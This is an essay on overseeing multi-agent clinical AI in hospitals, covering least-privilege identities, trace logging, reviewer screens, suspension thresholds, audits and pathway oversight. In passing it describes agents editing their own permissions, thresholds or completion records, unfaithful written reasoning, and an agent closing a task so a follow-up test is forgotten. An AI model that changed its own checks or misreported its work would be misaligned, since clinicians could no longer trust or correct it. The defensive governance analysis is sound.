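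Ordinary software can enforce some limits that the language model cannot override. Thongprayoon and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks drugs toxic to the kidneys when a patient's eGFR is below 30. Such rules are easy to run and behave the same way every time, but they can fail when their data are wrong or incomplete. A rule against combining this antibiotic with warfarin would not have protected the woman, because her medication list didn't include warfarin. A rule that blocked any prescription based on a list more than a month old might have.

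### Naming a person for each action

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" that can exist even where the law is clear. An organisation may never have assigned anyone to monitor and correct a system, or the people assigned may not do so in practice. Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at every stage, from design and purchase to the correction of errors.

Who should answer for an action depends on the kind of action. A clinician who confirms a prescription can answer for that prescription. Nobody sees an automatic action beforehand, so someone, such as the chief pharmacist for dose changes, has to answer for the rule that allows it. An escalated case needs a clinician on duty who has agreed to take it.

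Follow-up also needs an owner, because when a test is forgotten, nothing happens to alert anyone. Liu and Liu (2026), who also proposed the levels of autonomy, suggest a ledger of unfinished obligations in a separate paper, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*. Each entry gives the action, the deadline and the owner. Suppose the physician had noticed the warfarin, chosen another antibiotic and asked for a clotting test within three days, since many antibiotics alter warfarin's effect. The entry would name a nurse at the anticoagulation clinic as the owner and stay open until someone had reviewed the result or cancelled the test for a recorded reason. The nurse could pass the task to a colleague only if the colleague accepted it.

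Keeping such a ledger takes staff time, and naming someone in it achieves little if that person lacks the time or authority to act. Appointing one executive for all AI isn't enough either. In the Imprivata survey, 73% of organisations where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy reported unapproved deployments, compared with 44% of those where the head of information security oversaw it, though AI officers may simply find more of them.

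An agent can also keep running after its owner leaves. Brinsa reports that in September 2024 an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there.

### Giving each agent its own identity and permissions

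If an agent logs in under a physician's name, the hospital's records will show that the physician opened the chart and changed the order. An investigator may be unable to tell whether the physician or the agent did it. The agent can also do everything the physician's account allows, which is far more than one task requires. In the Imprivata survey, 35% of organisations ran agents under clinicians' identities, 46% mixed these with separate accounts for software, and only 16% used separate accounts alone.

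The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US body that advises on cybersecurity, recommends treating agents as a new category of insider with limited access to health records, according to Imprivata (2026). In *From Agents to Governance*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the security principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its task needs. They would expect a clinician to refuse an agent that asks for a patient's social history to renew a prescription.

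In the four-agent system, the records agent could read letters and prescriptions but change nothing. The laboratory agent could read results, and the treatment agent could search guidelines and interactions. Only the orchestrator could save a draft, and no agent could send an order. Liu and Liu add that an agent should not be able to change its own permissions, the thresholds that trigger an alarm or the evidence that a task is complete.

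Separate identities mean more accounts to create, review and close. Permissions also tend to grow, because widening an agent's access is a quick way to fix a fault and nobody has a reason to narrow it again. But permissions can also be too tight. The records agent might have used the old discharge letter because it had no access to current prescriptions. The draft that the physician reads should therefore show any agent requests that the software refused.

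### What the trace must hold

As Roberts and Kowalczyk argue, agents work too fast for anyone to watch, so people have to supervise them through a record of what they did. Hospitals already log who opened which patient record and when. For an agent, they also need to log the order of events and what each step led to. The table lists what an agent's trace should contain and how each item would help in the warfarin case.

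| Item | What to save | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and settings behind each agent | Whether investigators can rerun the same system |
| Prompts | Each agent's instructions and the messages it received | Whether the instructions told the records agent to prefer current prescriptions |
| Sources | Each document the agents used, with its date | That the list came from a letter older than the warfarin prescription |
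| Tool calls | Each search and its result, including errors and empty results | Whether the agent looked for current prescriptions and found none |
| Dissent | Each agent's first answer and any later change | Whether an agent raised a bleeding risk that the orchestrator left out |
| Approval | Who approved the plan and when, what was on the screen, and any edits | Whether the physician could see the letter's date |

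In *From principles to practice*, Ko (2026) asks for traceable sources and version management. Cao and colleagues would log prompts, tool calls and human overrides, and Thongprayoon and colleagues would also record the agent's reasoning. That reasoning is worth keeping, but only as a record of what the model wrote, because its written reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Storing text is cheap. Protecting a second copy of the patient's record costs more, as does keeping old versions of the model available, which a hospital usually has to negotiate with its vendor. Asking staff to write a justification for everything also takes their time. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) suggests a sensible limit, which is to record the clinician's interpretation only when the output materially affects care. The record should make it possible to reconstruct the decision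 without adding defensive paperwork.

Traces often fail because they contain only the final outputs. They can also fail less obviously, when an agent summarizes its earlier messages to save space and the system stores the summary in place of the originals. If the summary leaves out the date of the discharge letter, the trace lacks the same information as the paragraph the physician read. The hospital's software should therefore save each message when an agent sends it, and no agent should write or edit the record of its own work.

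### What the reviewer should see first

The screen's layout can make an error easier or harder to catch. It should show the evidence and any disagreement before the conclusion, because people defer more to a recommendation they see first, and physicians were good at checking AMIE's facts against the transcript.

For the woman on warfarin, the screen might first show her list of medicines, labelled "from a discharge letter" with the letter's date. Below that, it would show any conflict between the agents, such as a note of an irregular heartbeat beside a list with no blood thinner on it. The physician would then choose a treatment or confirm a few key facts before seeing the system's recommendation.

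In Mingels and Penders's study, Dutch clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to use and act on an output, while AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. For a physician with two minutes, the date of a letter is more useful than the model's average accuracy or an agent's contribution score.

If reading the evidence adds one minute to each review, a hospital with 1,000 drafts a week needs about 17 more hours of physicians' time each week. Screens like this usually fail because they show too much. When every draft comes with ten sources and three minor disagreements, reviewers learn to scroll past them. The display should show only evidence that could change the decision, and only disagreements about facts or actions, not wording.

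The interface should also show the agents' first answers. It should not show a green tick when the agents don't disagree, because agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right. The evidence for this whole design comes from other kinds of tools, and there seems to be no published trial of it with a multi-agent system.

### When to suspend the system

A hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using a system, because during a busy week staff will find reasons to wait. In an invented example from Cao and colleagues, an agent that writes discharge summaries falls below 95% accuracy after the hospital changes its note template. The director of clinical informatics returns to the previous version, or switches the agent off if the vendor's software doesn't allow that, and staff write the summaries by hand until the new version passes its tests.

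A threshold like this has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital checks 100 summaries a week and stops the agent whenever more than five are wrong. If the agent's true accuracy is 96%, which is acceptable, the hospital will still stop it about one week in five. If its accuracy falls to 90%, the hospital has about a 94% chance of stopping it in the first week. A larger sample reduces false alarms, or the hospital could check another 200 summaries after a mild breach before deciding whether to stop the agent.

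*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) points out that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one type of device or for one group of patients. It recommends that every model update be tested, approved and reversible. Some events should stop a system without any statistical analysis, such as an unannounced update, an interruption in current prescription data or a trace that has stopped recording.

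A hospital can restrict a system without stopping it completely. Liu and Liu distinguish four states: the system acts with full permissions, acts with narrower ones, only recommends, or hands control to a person. When a monitored figure crosses a limit, the system's permissions should narrow automatically, because an alert alone depends on someone reading it in time. Monitoring should continue in every state. Only a person should restore permissions, for a stated scope and period, even if the figures have recovered.

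The main problem with suspending a system is that people have to do its work again. If a physician needs ten minutes to write a plan, writing 1,000 plans a week takes about 167 hours. A hospital that has cut staff because of the system may be unable to stop it, even if its policy allows it to. Liu and Liu would test the handover by interrupting the agent at random and measuring how long a clinician takes to understand the case, list the unfinished tasks and accept responsibility for them. They argue that if staff cannot keep up with the alarms, the hospital should let the system do less or add supervisors instead of turning the alarms off.

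### Investigating an incident

After a serious error, the hospital should first protect other patients. If the records agent used one outdated letter, it may have used others, and a hospital with complete traces can search for every recent medication list that came from a discharge letter. Some of those patients may still be taking a dangerous combination of drugs, so staff should call them right away rather than wait for the final report, which may take months.

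Investigators then have to preserve the trace and the model version before an update replaces them, and rerun the case with and without a correction. Thongprayoon and colleagues would also examine when the agent acted, how clinicians interacted with it and whether it should have escalated the case. Agyei's framework includes telling the patient what happened and offering a way to seek redress. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that patients and frontline staff need an easy way to report problems, and that hospitals must report serious incidents to manufacturers and authorities as required.

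A full investigation takes clinicians and engineers away from other work, so a hospital can't do one for every error. It could fully investigate errors that caused or nearly caused serious harm, and count the rest by type. Near misses deserve the same attention as injuries because they reveal the same faults with less harm to patients, but staff will report them only if they don't expect to be blamed.

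Investigators often stop too early, once they have identified the physician who signed or the agent with the worst score, so the next patient faces the same danger. An investigation should end with a tested change, such as a rule about how old the list can be, and a count of how often the error still occurs.

Some faults never produce an obvious incident. An agent that escalates every case a few hours late may harm a few patients in each hospital without anyone connecting the cases. Liu and Liu recommend tracking missed monitoring, late escalations and tasks without an owner, and comparing the results with those for similar patients managed by people without the agent. Comparing the system only with its own past would miss a fault present since launch.

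### What review and audits can catch

Suppose the four-agent system drafts 1,000 treatment plans a week, 20 of which (2%) contain a serious error, and a physician reviews every plan before it takes effect. If reviewers catch 70% of the serious errors, 6 reach patients each week, and if they catch 40%, 12 do. At two minutes a plan, review takes about 33 hours a week in either case, so a hospital can't tell from the cost of physicians' time whether review is working.

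A hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage X-rays. The software would add known errors to some drafts and block those drafts from taking effect. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%, which is precise enough to rule out 40%. Staff need to know about the practice, and the planted errors should resemble the system's real errors.

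An audit answers a different question, which is how many errors remain after review. Auditors take a random sample of approved plans and check each one thoroughly against the full record. If a share *p* of plans contains a serious error, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. So if an audit of 300 plans finds no serious error, the true rate is probably below about 1%. The 3/*n* rule used earlier comes from this calculation. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 plans without a serious error. At ten minutes per plan, the smaller audit takes 50 hours and the larger one takes 500.

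Even a 1% rate would mean ten serious errors a week in this hospital. In the scenario where reviewers let 6 errors through, an audit of 300 plans would find none of them about 16% of the time, and managers could easily take that as proof of safety. Auditors also miss errors, and if they recognise only 70% of the serious ones they see, a clean audit of 300 plans shows only that the rate is probably below 1.4%.

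The hospital could instead use its 33 hours to review only the drafts that involve high-risk drugs or patients with several illnesses. Suppose there are 200 of these drafts, and they contain 15 of the 20 serious errors. Reviewers would then have ten minutes for each draft.

| Use of 33 hours | Serious errors caught | Serious errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts for two minutes, catching 40% | 8 | 12 |
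| All 1,000 drafts for two minutes, catching 70% | 14 | 6 |
| The 200 riskiest drafts for ten minutes, catching 80% | 12 | 8 |

Targeted review works better than a hurried review of every decision but worse than a careful one. A hospital therefore can't choose sensibly between targeted and full review until it has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch and found out where the serious errors occur.

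### Every case, a sample or the whole pathway

Some proposals for oversight require a clinician to approve every output, others call for checking a sample afterwards, and a few involve following the patient's care over time and bringing in a clinician at critical points. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026), existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as systems become more autonomous, or what level of review remains meaningful.

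Of the three forms of oversight, only having a clinician approve every case gives each patient a chance of having an error caught before treatment. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that patients cannot rely on this approval as a failsafe and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In his example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as probably cancerous, but the physician considers it a harmless cyst. The physician may order a needless biopsy by accepting the flag, but rejecting it means extra documentation and, if the tool was right, liability for a late diagnosis. Baydili and colleagues also consider a human in the loop insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect the errors, lack the time to look for them or face too many recommendations.

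These objections are strongest against review done in bad conditions. Reviewing every case is defensible when an error could cause serious or lasting harm, the reviewer can learn something the system doesn't know, and there are few enough cases to review each one properly. The antibiotic for the woman on warfarin meets the first two conditions, since a wrong choice can kill her and one question would reveal that she takes warfarin. If the hospital can't meet the third, it should reduce the number of drafts before it stops reviewing every case.

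Checking a sample takes much less work, but it mainly protects future patients. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 plans contained a serious error at the start, an audit of 50 plans will include on average only one of those 20, and that patient's treatment may already have begun. Baydili and colleagues would accept checks after the fact for administrative tasks, but want controls beforehand for decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Sampling is also defensible for some small clinical actions if they are frequent and easy to reverse and someone will notice a mistake before it does harm. Reminders about routine blood tests would qualify.

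A hospital can move from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample as evidence accumulates. Thongprayoon and colleagues recommend starting with advice and coordination and adding limited autonomous actions later. A hospital could review every case until thorough audits of, say, 3,000 plans had found no serious error, and then switch to sampling for the safest group of cases. It would restart the count if it changed the backbone model.

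Neither method works well when the danger comes from a combination of actions. Liu and Liu describe a patient who takes warfarin after a blood clot and is travelling when his next clotting test is due. Following rules that a clinician approved, an agent postpones the test briefly, continues his usual dose, reports that his last result was in range and closes the task. A physician could reasonably approve each step, and an auditor who sampled any one of them would find nothing wrong. But closing the task may remove the only reminder of the postponed test, and nobody is responsible for making sure the test is done.

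Under their proposal, the test would stay in the ledger, and software separate from the agent would monitor the deadline. If the deadline was near and nobody had confirmed a test, the agent would lose its permission to postpone again or change the dose, though it could still contact the patient. The anticoagulation service would get the history, the last result with its date and the unfinished task. The handover would be complete only when a clinician there had understood the case and accepted responsibility for it, not just acknowledged an alert.

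The right time to intervene depends on whether someone can still correct the problem. Liu and Liu call this the recovery margin and divide it into three parts: the patient's physical condition, the time and staff available, and the quality of the information. A strong score on one part should not hide a dangerous gap in another. For example, an old test result is a reason for doubt even if it was normal. The same delay leaves less margin for a patient who lives far from a laboratory, so a schedule that is safe in a city may be unsafe in a rural clinic.

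Pathway oversight is the most demanding of the three, and nobody has tested it in practice. It needs new software, agreed limits for each condition and clinicians who are free to take over. Liu and Liu acknowledge that it could produce too many alarms or train people to approve without thinking. It also has to measure the quality of care as well as task completion. In one benchmark they cite, agents completed 93 to 100% of their tasks, but the quality of their triage ranged from 32 to 88%.

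The method makes most sense for care that runs for weeks or months, such as adjusting warfarin or following up abnormal results, where an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. Liu and Liu accept that it may add little to a short task that ends with a clinician's review.
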